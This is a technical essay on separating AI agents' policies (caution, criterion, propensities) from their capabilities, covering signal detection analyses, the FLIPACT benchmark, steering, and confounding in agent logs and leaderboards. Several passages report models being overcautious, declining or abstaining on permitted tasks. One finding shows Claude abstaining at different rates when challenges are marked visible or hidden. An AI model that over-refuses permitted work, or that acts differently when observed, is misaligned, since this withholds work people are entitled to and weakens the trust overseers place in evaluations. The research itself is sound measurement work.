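The two can differ a great deal. *Toward Agentic Governance* (Zhang, Chu and Krishnan, 2026) uses about 71,000 pairs of a post and a reply that challenges it, from the public discussion sites Reddit and Moltbook. An agent could answer a challenge with substance, acknowledge it briefly, or take no action. The researchers gave six systems the same policy texts and recorded how often each took no action. One text told the agent to decline everything, and another was a conditional policy they had fitted to data on Claude's behaviour.

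| System | No policy text | Conditional policy fitted to Claude | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 66.5% | 93.5% |
| Codex | 12.3% | 40.6% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.2% | 40.9% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 31.7% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0% | 33.4% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.2% |

Under the conditional policy, Llama 3.1 8B didn't abstain at all. It was clearly able to abstain, because it did so 94.2% of the time when told to decline everything. (The true figure is probably higher. In a spot check of ten responses that the software had classed as engagement, five were polite refusals. The same fault could hide a few refusals behind the 0.0%.)

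Zhang, Chu and Krishnan suggest that the text may be badly calibrated for models other than Claude, or that Llama's training to be helpful outweighs it, but they tested neither idea. Another possible explanation is that an order to decline everything requires no judgement, whereas a conditional policy requires the model to recognise when the condition holds. If the model never recognises the condition, it will never abstain, even if it would otherwise follow the policy.

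Whatever the cause, an experimenter who recorded only the prompt would list all six systems as running the same policy, even though their actual abstention rates ranged from 0% to 66.5%. Even equal rates would not show that two systems follow the same policy. Codex and gpt-oss-20B both declined about 41% of challenges, but they may have declined different ones.

A harness can also change the enacted policy without containing any explicit rule about it. Through a bare programming interface, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 40.5% of challenges marked as visible to other users and 35.4% of those marked as hidden. When the same model ran inside Anthropic's command-line agent, which adds its own instructions and tools, it declined 51.3% and 20.0%, a gap about six times as large.

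### Where policy meets ability

The Llama result raises an awkward case for the definition, in which the model cannot follow its instruction. "Submit only fixes you are at least 90% sure of" requires the model to have a usable estimate of its own chances. Without one, it may hand back bugs more or less at random. That is still a policy, though a poor one that nobody asked for, and the model's failure to follow the instructed policy is a matter of capability. So finding that an instruction to be cautious did not help does not show that caution would not help. The company could test whether caution helps by having the harness hand back the doubtful bugs, using a measure of doubt that does not depend on the model's cooperation.

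A habit of checking one's work is harder to classify, because it can raise the success rate and so look like ability. Suppose the company tells its strong model, which fixes 72 of 100 bugs when bold, to review every fix before submitting it. The model catches 14 of its 28 wrong fixes and repairs 7 of them, but it also ruins 2 good ones, so its score rises to 77. The weak model, given the same instruction, starts from 60, repairs 3 wrong fixes and ruins 6 good ones, so its score falls to 57. Both models followed the same rule of checking every fix, but they differed in capability, meaning how well they could tell good fixes from bad ones and repair the bad ones.

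A policy can therefore raise or lower the success rate, so we cannot define policy as whatever leaves success unchanged. This is one reason to define capability *under stated conditions*, which include whether the agent checks its work. If training has made checking so automatic that no instruction or harness can switch it off, the distinction between policy and capability still makes sense, but nobody can measure it. In practice, the habit then counts as part of what the model can do.

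A refusal can also look like inability. When an agent replies that it cannot open a file, the verifier records a failure whether the agent lacks the skill or has learned to leave such files alone. If the agent opens the file after the instruction is reworded, it had the ability all along, but if every rewording fails, both explanations remain possible. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama 3.2 to give answers beyond its knowledge, but its measured tendency stayed on the prudent side. They could not tell whether the model was unable to follow the prompts or was resisting them. The same ambiguity arises in safety tests when a model refuses a harmful request.

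### Sensitivity and criterion

When we know which cases call for action, we can use *signal detection theory* to separate an agent's judgement from its readiness to act. The *hit rate* $H$ is the share of cases calling for action in which the agent acts, and the *false alarm rate* $FA$ is the share of the other cases in which it acts.

The theory treats each case as giving the agent some amount of evidence $x$ in favour of acting. In the simplest version, $x$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both kinds of case. The curve for cases that call for action centres on $+d'/2$ and the curve for the rest on $-d'/2$, so $d'$ is the distance between them. The agent acts whenever $x$ exceeds a threshold $c$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

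$$H = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad FA = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right).$$

Let $z$ be the inverse of $\Phi$. Applying it to both sides gives $z(H) = d'/2 - c$ and $z(FA) = -d'/2 - c$. Subtracting one from the other leaves $d'$, and adding them leaves $-2c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(FA)\right).$$

The *sensitivity*, $d'$, is how well the agent distinguishes cases that call for action from those that do not. The *criterion*, $c$, is how much evidence the agent requires before it acts. It is positive for a cautious agent and negative for a bold one.

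The table compares a weaker, bold agent with a stronger, cautious one on tasks where 80% of cases call for action. The bold agent has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31. Since $z(0.84)$ is 0.99 and $z(0.31)$ is −0.50, its $d'$ is about 1.5. It makes the right decision in $0.8 \times 0.84 + 0.2 \times 0.69$ of all cases, or 81%. The same arithmetic gives the other figures.

| Agent | $H$ | $FA$ | $d'$ | $c$ | Right when 80% of cases call for action | Right when 20% do |
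|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, bold | 0.84 | 0.31 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 81% | 72% |
| Stronger, cautious | 0.58 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.77 | 66% | 88% |

The stronger agent loses by 15 points although it is better at telling the cases apart. It demands so much evidence before acting that it misses 42% of the cases where it should have acted, and those cases make up 80% of the test. If they made up only 20%, the same agent would beat the same opponent by 16 points. The weaker agent's 81% is only one point more than an agent would score by always acting.

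We can also ask how each agent would do with a better threshold. If $p$ is the share of cases that call for action and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best criterion is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For $p = 0.8$, this threshold is about −0.71 for the stronger agent and −0.93 for the weaker one, and using it they would be right in about 88% and 85% of cases respectively. The stronger agent needs a different instruction, but the weaker one is already close to the best it can do and would need better judgement to improve much.

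### Nearly the same accuracy, opposite habits

Real models produce the same pattern. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give an example from When2Call, a benchmark where a model must decide whether a request calls for a software tool. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, have balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 (the average of the hit rate and the rate of correctly holding back). But Gemma rarely calls the tool, even where it should (criterion +0.76), while Phi calls it on most requests, including many where it should not (criterion −0.64). A developer who saw only the accuracies might apply the same remedy to both models, which would make one of them worse.

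Abstention on factual questions raises a similar problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. OpenAI argued that ranking models by accuracy rewards guessing. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, but it would rank lower if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 4% of the credit for a correct one.

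These figures are not enough to calculate $d'$ for either model, because we don't know which of the unanswered questions gpt-5-thinking-mini would have got right. It was right on 46% of the questions it answered, against 24% for o4-mini. If it abstained at random, it would score about 46% when made to answer every question, indicating far more knowledge than o4-mini has. If it abstained only where it would have been wrong, it would score 22% when made to answer every question, and its advantage would lie entirely in identifying the questions it would get wrong. Running it again with an instruction to answer every question would help distinguish between these possibilities.

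### Computing the evidence by rule

A criterion calculated this way depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so a $c$ of 0.4 on one set of questions may not mean the same caution as a $c$ of 0.4 on another. Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT, released in October 2026, to provide a common scale.

Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. The state of the room is a whole number $v$, with the goal at 0, so "very dry" is −2. A tool has a direction $\delta$, either +1 or −1, and a strength $\mu$ of 1, 2 or 3. Using it moves the state to $v + \delta\mu$. The evidence for acting is how much closer this brings the room to its goal,

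$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + \delta\mu|,$$

and the correct answer is Yes only if $\Delta U$ is above 0. A humidifier of strength 2 brings the very dry room exactly to its goal, for a score of +2. An industrial dehumidifier of strength 3 takes it from −2 to −5, for a score of −3. In a dangerously wet room the right answers are reversed. A model that knows what a humidifier does must therefore still read the state of the room to answer correctly.

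Dong and colleagues fit each model's answers with a logistic curve,

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid \Delta U) = \sigma(a(\Delta U - \tau)).$$

The slope $a$ corresponds to sensitivity, and the criterion is $\tau$, the amount of evidence at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. A model that followed the rule without bias would have a $\tau$ near zero. If $\tau$ is positive, the model answers Yes less often than the rule warrants.

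Language models labelled the properties of the tools, so some labels may be wrong. When another model relabelled a sample of 150 tools, it agreed on the exact strength only 67% of the time, though it never differed by more than one step. Dong and colleagues then changed labels at random, at about the rate at which the two sets of labels disagreed. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, and the errors made models look slightly bolder, so labelling errors cannot explain why so many appear cautious.

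They tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity rose with model size within most families, as one would expect of a capability. In Qwen3, for example, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The exception was Qwen3.5, which peaked at 9 billion. Sensitivity also correlated with $d'$ on three of four outside benchmarks, at 0.67 to 0.70 across 18 models. On the fourth, When2Tool, the correlation was 0.02.

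The criterion followed size much less closely. Of the 21 models whose criterion could be estimated well (all with step-by-step reasoning switched off), 18 were cautious. The January 2025 release of Mistral-Small-24B was cautious, at +2.18, while the June 2025 release, with the same number of parameters, was bold, at −1.10. So the developer's later training, or something else that changed between releases, can make a cautious model bold without making it larger.

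Within several families, $\tau$ did drift towards zero as models grew. The trend vanished when Dong and colleagues pooled all the models, because families differ in their typical criterion. In these data $\tau$ is very nearly $-0.09 + 3.22\,c/d'$, so a larger model can look bolder on this scale only because it is more sensitive. For example, if two models both had a $c$ of 0.6, the smaller one with a $d'$ of 0.8 would have a $\tau$ of about 2.3, and the larger one with a $d'$ of 1.2 would have a $\tau$ of about 1.5.

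The logistic fit also calls for caution because it assumes that more evidence steadily produces more Yes answers, whereas the models mostly responded to whether the tool helped and ignored how much it helped. The median rate of Yes answers was 13% at a score of −1, 40% at 0, 43% at +1 and 46% at +3. (A score of 0 means that the tool pushes in the right direction but overshoots, like an ice bath for someone slightly hot.) Nine of the 21 models answered Yes to fewer than half the questions at every score, so their $\tau$ is an extrapolation, and Dong and colleagues advise reading only its sign and rank.

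Some of the apparent caution also comes from a preference for the word "No". To measure this preference, the study asked 16 of the models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that No meant acting. A preference for No raises the criterion under the normal wording and lowers it under the reversed wording by the same amount, $b$. Half the difference between the two criteria is therefore $b$, and their average is the threshold on the evidence. Qwen3.5-4B had a criterion of +3.57 under the normal wording, but its preference for No was +3.99, which leaves a slightly bold threshold of −0.42. Three other models showed the same pattern, and the remaining twelve were still cautious after the correction.

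The most serious limit is that a model's criterion on FLIPACT is a poor predictor of its criterion on other tests. The correlation was −0.01 with When2Call, −0.02 with QuestBench, which asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve, and 0.19 with When2Tool. It was 0.51 with a function-calling benchmark, but fell to 0.21 without the three models that acted most readily. Eighteen models with similar criteria may be too few to reveal a relation, or caution about humidifiers may differ from caution about software tools. So far, the results don't support treating a criterion from one benchmark as a general trait of the model. All the models were also open and of moderate size, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

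### Moving the criterion on purpose

If sensitivity and criterion are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues tried this with *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. They derived the pattern from the difference between the model's internal activity when it answered Yes and when it answered No. With steering, Mistral-Small-24B called a tool on 55% of When2Call requests, up from 37%. Its criterion fell from +0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy dropped by about 3 points.

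The effect was weaker in other models. Of the 16 they tried, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only 4 also passed the checks against random directions and against known directions for refusal and flattery. The finding that steering largely preserved sensitivity is also partly a result of the method, because they kept only steering strengths at which $d'$ stayed within 25% of its original value.

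Their next experiment is better evidence. They trained four models to imitate the answers of their own steered copies, then tested them without steering on questions they had not trained on. Qwen3-8B's criterion went from +2.33 to −2.11, while its sensitivity went from 0.47 to 0.55, a change within the margin of error. No model's sensitivity changed significantly, though for two of the four the data were too noisy to rule out a modest change. On six other benchmarks, every model also became readier to act wherever the researchers could score it. Accuracy rose where the model had started out cautious and mostly fell where it had started out bold. So shifting a model's criterion on FLIPACT also shifts its criterion on other tests, even though its criterion on FLIPACT doesn't predict what its criterion on another test will be.

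Qwen3-8B's results on QuestBench also show how caution can look like inability. One part of the benchmark has 288 pairs, each containing a complete word problem and the same problem with facts missing. Before the training, the model answered No to both problems in 187 pairs, meaning that it lacked the information to solve them. Its internal preference for Yes over No was still higher for the complete problem in 92% of the 288 pairs, so it could usually tell the problems apart even when its answers were the same. After the training, it answered both problems correctly in 117 of those 187 pairs and said Yes to both in 59.

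Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity on new FLIPACT questions in all four models and brought the criterion close to zero, so ordinary training can change both at once. Letting a model reason before it answers, a habit close to checking, raised sensitivity in models of 4 billion parameters and below. In several larger models, it left sensitivity about the same and made the model less cautious.

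$d'$ can change even when sensitivity has not, because its formula assumes that the evidence varies equally in both kinds of case. If it does not, moving the threshold changes $z(H)$ by some factor $s$ other than 1 times the change in $z(FA)$, and $d'$ shifts although the agent's judgement has stayed the same. For Qwen3-8B on QuestBench, $s$ was 1.42 and the criterion moved by 1.99. From those two values alone, we would expect $d'$ to rise by about 0.69, and Dong and colleagues observed a rise of 0.72. Sensitivity can also be measured without a threshold, as the probability that a random case calling for action ranks above a random case that does not, and this probability barely changed.

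Unequal variation seems to be common. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three small models answer factual questions and measured how well the probability a model gave its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones. The factor $s$ was below 1 in all 42 conditions, so a bolder threshold would lower $d'$ in each of them. Raising the *temperature*, a setting for how randomly a model picks its words, shifted both the criterion and the threshold-free measure of sensitivity, though Cacioli had expected it to shift only the criterion. Sensitivity shifted because a higher temperature changes the answers themselves, and the measure rose even as one model's accuracy on trivia fell from 59% to 34%. An evaluator who wants to move only the criterion therefore shouldn't use temperature.

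There is also evidence that a developer's training changes real sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) compared six open models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When the models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average. When they judged whether statements containing a "not" were true, it improved the answers of several models. In both tasks, a simple classifier could read the right answer from the models' internal activity, so the information was there and post-training changed how well the answers used it. This doesn't contradict the FLIPACT experiments, because it concerns ordinary post-training rather than a deliberate shift of the criterion. But it means we can't assume that two versions of a model differ only in policy just because they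 started from the same raw model.

### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

Signal detection fits decisions with two options and a known right answer. Many tendencies, such as risk aversion, affect behaviour in more complicated ways, and either too much or too little of them can cause failure. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a subject can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. Trained-in caution is a propensity in this sense, and so are tendencies unrelated to when to act, such as a preference for red over blue.

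Item response theory assumes that more ability never hurts, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replaced its rising curve with a hill. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A very risk-averse model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, and both are wrong. Let $\theta$ be the model's risk aversion, and let $b_l$ and $b_u$ be the lower and upper limits of the range in which it tends to choose well. The probability of success is

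$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma(a'(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a'(b_u - \theta))}{\sigma(a' r)^2}, \qquad r = \frac{b_u - b_l}{2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1.$$

The first factor in the numerator is small when the AI model has too little of the tendency, and the second is small when it has too much. The statistical model is called *bilogistic* because it multiplies these two logistic curves. The denominator makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the range. The adjusted slope $a'$ makes the curve steeper when the range is narrow, which keeps the probability close to 50% at the limits of the range. If $b_u$ goes to infinity, so that no amount of the tendency is too much, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model of ability.

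For the gamble, the limits are −3 and 1. With $a = 1$, a model with a risk aversion of −1 always chooses well. A model at the upper limit of 1 does so about 54% of the time, and a model at 2 or −4 about 17% of the time. A single failure therefore doesn't show whether the model's risk aversion is too high or too low. Estimating $\theta$ requires many questions with different limits, and the method picks the value that makes the model's whole record of successes and failures most likely.

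Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models on four tendencies, using easy questions so that lack of ability would cause few failures. Prompts told each model to lean towards one side or the other, at seven levels from −3 to +3. For most combinations of model and tendency, the measured $\theta$ had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the instructed level. In the exceptions, the enacted policy again differed from the instructed one. On introversion, the same kind of prompts produced a correlation of 0.99 for Llama 3.3 and only 0.12 for Nemotron.

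They then tested whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. Each question had ratings for how much it demands each of 18 abilities, and they trained a classifier on these ratings to predict whether a model would answer correctly. A second classifier also received ratings of the propensities each question calls for. They scored both classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

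On 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, the classifier using abilities alone averaged between 0.67 and 0.69. Adding a rating for the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge raised the average by just under 0.02. A further test used six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity. When the classifier was trained on questions from the same benchmarks, propensity ratings added only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When it predicted results on a benchmark it had never seen, they added 0.019, with gains for 10 of the 12 models.

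The improvement is small but probably real, and it appears where prediction is hardest. It suggests that knowing which tendencies a question calls for helps to predict success. As Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe the classifier, its inputs are ratings of the questions and do not include the model's own $\theta$, so the result does not directly test whether a $\theta$ measured on one set of questions predicts the same model's behaviour on another.

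The ratings are also rough. Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities. One language model wrote each question for a known range, and another rated the question without seeing that range. The rater recovered both limits of the range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%. An unbiased prompt and a mildly biased one differ by only one level, so the scale is better suited to finding strong tendencies than to ranking models that differ slightly.

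## How pooled comparisons mix model and policy effects

Measuring a criterion or a propensity takes a purpose-built test, but most people who compare agents use existing records, such as session logs, leaderboards and users' votes, which mix runs from many models. To find out whether a policy helps, an analyst may take the average result of all the runs that followed it and subtract the average result of all the runs that did not. This difference, called a pooled contrast, reliably measures the policy's effect only if both sets of runs come from the same models in the same proportions.

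Suppose the software company introduces a rule that an agent must reproduce a bug before trying to fix it. The rule raises the strong model's success rate from 72% to 77% and the weak model's from 60% to 65%. The engineers trust the weak model less, so they switch the rule on mostly for that model.

| | Strong model | Weak model | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rule | 77 of 100 | 260 of 400 | 337 of 500 (67.4%) |
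| Without the rule | 288 of 400 | 60 of 100 | 348 of 500 (69.6%) |

Over all runs, the rule appears to cost the company 2.2 points, although it helps both models.

### The algebra of pooling

Let $w_{1t}$ be the share of the runs under the policy that come from tier $t$, and $\mu_{1t}$ their average result. Let $w_{0t}$ and $\mu_{0t}$ be the same quantities for the runs without the policy. The pooled contrast is $\sum_t w_{1t}\mu_{1t} - \sum_t w_{0t}\mu_{0t}$. If we add and subtract $\sum_t w_{1t}\mu_{0t}$, which is the average that the models under the policy would have reached without it, we get

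$$\bar y_1 - \bar y_0 = \underbrace{\sum_t w_{1t}(\mu_{1t} - \mu_{0t})}_{\text{policy term}} + \underbrace{\sum_t (w_{1t} - w_{0t})\,\mu_{0t}}_{\text{mix term}}.$$

The policy term averages the policy's effect within each tier. The mix term is the difference in how the two sets of models would perform without the policy, and it is zero when the shares match. In the company's case, the policy term is 5 points. The mix term is $(0.2 - 0.8) \times 72 + (0.8 - 0.2) \times 60 = -7.2$ points, and the two add up to −2.2. Random assignment would bring the mix term close to zero, but more runs of the same kind would not.

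The company's table is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relation that holds within every group reverses or disappears in the pooled data. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tests language models with a textbook version. One university department admits a smaller share of its applicants overall than another does, but a larger share of both its science and its humanities applicants. This can happen if more of its applicants come from the group with the lower admission rate.

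The paradox also occurs in evaluations of language models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The results pooled over all contexts showed no such effect, but in ambiguous contexts bias grew significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. Similarly, the criterion's drift with size disappeared when Dong and colleagues combined model families.

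### A log with one tier in common

The gptme project, which develops a harness of the same name, also runs an autonomous agent called Bob. *Confounded Experiments in Agent Evaluation* (Bob, 2026) describes a log of the agent's work sessions. The log, published on a project blog, is small and its sessions were not randomly assigned, but it includes the counts needed to separate a pooled comparison into its components.

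Each session ran either in gptme or in Claude Code, and a language model graded the work from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.615 in Claude Code and 0.553 in gptme. A program used these grades to decide where to send new sessions, favouring whichever harness seemed likelier to be the better one, and it began to send most of the work to Claude Code. The project had spent months tuning gptme, so the result looked odd, and a breakdown by model explained it. (Opus and Sonnet are Anthropic's more and less expensive models here, and the budget tier includes DeepSeek and Kimi.)

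| Harness | Opus | Sonnet | Budget models | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.650 (1,249 sessions) | 0.555 (738) | none | 0.615 |
| gptme | none | 0.588 (241) | 0.543 (786) | 0.553 |

On Sonnet, the only tier that ran in both harnesses, gptme leads by 3.3 points, where a point is a hundredth of a grade. The pooled gap, calculated from the four cells before rounding, is 6.1 points in favour of Claude Code. If the harness makes the same difference to every model, the policy term (here a harness term) is −3.3 points and the mix term is +9.4. On that assumption, Claude Code leads the pooled comparison only because it ran Opus.

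This assumption can't be checked from the log, because no Opus session ran in gptme and no budget model ran in Claude Code. Claude Code might suit Opus better than Sonnet. If it raised Opus's grade by more than about 2 points compared with gptme, it would be the better harness for the mix of sessions it ran, even though it does worse with Sonnet. The grades in the log are as consistent with such a gain as with a uniform loss of 3.3 points.

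According to the post, "almost 35%" of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, but its table shows 1,249 of 1,987, or 63%. The table is probably right, because a 63% share reproduces Claude Code's published average of 0.615, while a 35% share would have given about 0.59.

Someone comparing models could make the reverse error and attribute a harness effect to the models. The 10.7-point gap between Opus and the budget models includes a harness difference, because all the Opus sessions ran in Claude Code and all the budget sessions ran in gptme. If Claude Code lowers every model's result by 3.3 points, the gap due to the models alone is 14.0 points. Adding Opus's lead over Sonnet within Claude Code (9.5 points) to Sonnet's lead over the budget models within gptme (4.5 points) gives the same figure, under the same assumption that model and harness effects add.

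Even the comparison within Sonnet is uncertain. The post doesn't report how much the grades vary. If their standard deviation were 0.2, the standard error of the 3.3-point lead would be about 1.5 points, and the lead would be just over two standard errors. The two harnesses may also have received different work. According to the post, gptme sessions often did maintenance, and the grader marked them down for not bringing in revenue. This complaint appeared in 69% of low-graded gptme sessions and 10% of high-graded Claude Code sessions. This difference is weak evidence that the grader is biased, because any complaint should be more common in low-graded sessions.

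Bob addresses this by keeping a separate running estimate for each combination of harness and tier. This is an improvement for Sonnet, but the program will have no data on gptme with Opus until it runs sessions with that combination.

### Lack of overlap

The empty cells in the log show a *lack of overlap*, meaning that some groups appear under only one of the conditions being compared. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) defines the *common support* of a comparison as the groups in which every agent has at least one run. The groups in the paper are mostly groups of tasks, but the definition works equally well for tiers. In the gptme log, the common support is Sonnet alone, with 979 of 3,014 sessions, or about a third. An analyst can either guess the missing averages from a statistical model to get an answer for all tiers, or restrict the question to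 Sonnet and get an answer that applies only to Sonnet.

Where there is overlap, we can remove the mix term by *direct standardisation*. This means choosing one set of weights $\pi_x$ for the groups and applying it to both conditions:

$$\hat\psi(a) = \sum_x \pi_x\, \hat p_{a,x}.$$

Here $\hat p_{a,x}$ is the success rate of condition $a$ in group $x$. If the company gives its strong and weak models equal weight, the success rates are 71% with the new rule and 66% without it, which gives the true effect of 5 points.

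The choice of weights matters when a policy helps one model and harms another. The previous section's instruction to review every fix raised the strong model's score by 5 points and lowered the weak model's by 3. With equal weights, the instruction raises the average score by 1 point. If the strong model's weight falls to 37.5%, the average doesn't change, and below that the instruction lowers it. Huang recommends calculating how far the weights must move before a lead disappears, because a lead that survives only a small shift may not hold for a buyer with a different mix of models.

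### What a public leaderboard can tell

Huang says that claims about models alone require testing each model in several harnesses and each harness with several models. Public leaderboards partly meet this requirement, because many teams submit agents and some use the same models. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by model and harness, but only 61 of the 134 had a usable model label. Those 61 entries covered 34 harnesses and 30 models but only 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations.

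Among models that appeared in at least two harnesses, the median gap between a model's lowest and highest scores was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine harnesses and fixed between 168 and 317 of the 500 bugs, a gap of 29.8 points. Among harnesses used with several models, the median gap between a harness's lowest and highest scores was 12.0 points. The top thirty entries on the leaderboard span 8.8 points, so a gap between two of them could easily come from the harness.

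Some of that variation would appear even without a change of model or harness. In five cases, a team submitted the same pairing more than once, and the median range of scores was 5.4 points. One harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 198, 277 and 314 bugs in three submissions on different dates, presumably because its developers kept improving it. The 5.4 and 15.6 points are not quite comparable, because a range tends to grow with the number of scores it covers and nearly all the repeated pairings had only two.

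Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula in which each score is the sum of a general average, a harness effect and a model effect. They applied it to 20 combinations that share enough models and harnesses to be compared. Harness effects spanned 37.6 points and model effects 47.9, and the formula explained 98.9% of the variance. This close fit is weak evidence that the effects add, because with ten harnesses and seven models the formula has 16 adjustable numbers and would fit 20 scores closely whether or not they do.

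A more direct test by Liu and colleagues points the other way. They found nine cases in which two harnesses had each run the same two models. In six of them, the gap between the harnesses differed significantly between the models, and in two of those six, the order of the harnesses reversed. For example, Agentless and EPAM AI/Run changed places between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with a swing of 15.1 points. Because the effect of the harness depends on the model, no fixed correction for the harness can turn these scores into a ranking of models.

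Liu and colleagues do not interpret any of these ranges as the effect of changing a harness. Teams choose a harness and a model together and tune each to the other, so a harness's apparent effect includes the team's skill, effort and access to models. The entries that can be classified also over-represent models that several teams happened to build around. Because most pairings of harness and model appear only once, chance variation between runs is mixed in with these other effects. The data do support the conclusion that scores on this leaderboard depend on more than the model.

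A controlled experiment suggests that the ranges could be a misleading guide to what happens when one person swaps harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three harnesses on the same 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The model and harness shares are small because the outcome of a single run depends mostly on the task and chance. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome cannot exceed 0.25, so the typical deviation due to the model is at most about 8 percentage points, and that due to the harness at most about 3.

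The model therefore mattered more than the harness. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse, probably because they compared similar models in very different harnesses, whereas two of the three harnesses in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* offer similar tools for reading, searching and editing files. The harness did affect token use in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

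### Adjusting by regression

When a record contains too few matched runs to compare models within tiers, an analyst can try *regression adjustment*, which means fitting a formula with a separate term for the unwanted influence and then comparing the models' own terms. The best-known example involves chat models rather than agents. On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that model A beats model B is $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$, where $\beta$ is a model's strength.

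Voters may prefer long, neatly formatted answers regardless of their content. The length and layout of an answer are not a policy in the sense of a rule about when to act, but they raise the same problem, since they are habits that can lift a model's score without any gain in capability. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, therefore added style to the formula. For length alone, their version is

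$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z), \qquad z = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B},$$

where $L$ is the length of an answer in tokens and $\gamma$ is the reward voters give for length. Dividing by the total makes a 20-token difference count for much more between short answers than between long ones. (They also rescale $z$ so that they can compare length with other features.)

Suppose two models are equally good, but A writes 300 tokens where B writes 100, so $z$ is 0.5. If $\gamma$ is 1, A wins 62% of the votes. Under the ordinary formula, A would appear stronger by 0.5, or about 87 points on the usual Elo scale, but including the length term removes this lead.

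Li and colleagues' method, which LMSYS (2024) first posted in August, adjusted for length, headers, bold text and lists, of which length mattered most. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone.

Regression has the same overlap problem. If A's answers were always three times as long as B's, their contests would identify only the sum $\beta_A - \beta_B + 0.5\gamma$, and any split between strength and length would fit equally well. The formula separates the two by using other contests to estimate $\gamma$, which assumes that voters reward length equally regardless of the models or the question.

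Arena's practice reflects doubts about that assumption. Arena's *FAQ* says the site extends the Bradley–Terry model to control for style. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in August 2025 Arena went back to the ordinary formula as the default for ranking models that search the web, because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases it had noticed in a new source of votes. One was a preference for the answer on the left, and the other was an advantage for models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

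### When the adjustment removes capability

Adjusting for an answer's position on the screen is easy to justify because a model's capability doesn't affect where its answer appears. Adjusting for length is harder to justify. A better model may write longer answers because it includes more useful information, and adjusting for length then removes part of what the ranking should measure, a problem called *over-adjustment*.

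A simple formula makes the problem clear. Let $\theta$ be a model's capability, and suppose that its typical length is $L = k\theta + u$, where $k$ is the extra length that comes with capability and $u$ is a habit unrelated to it, such as padding. If voters respond directly to capability at a rate $a$ and to length at a rate $\gamma$, then the strength estimated without adjustment is

$$\beta_{\text{raw}} = a\theta + \gamma L = (a + \gamma k)\theta + \gamma u,$$

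while the adjusted strength is $a\theta$. The full effect of capability is $(a + \gamma k)\theta$, and neither estimate equals it. The raw one includes the padding, and the adjusted one omits the benefit of having more to say. With $a = 0.6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $k = 0.2$, the adjustment discards a quarter of the effect of capability.

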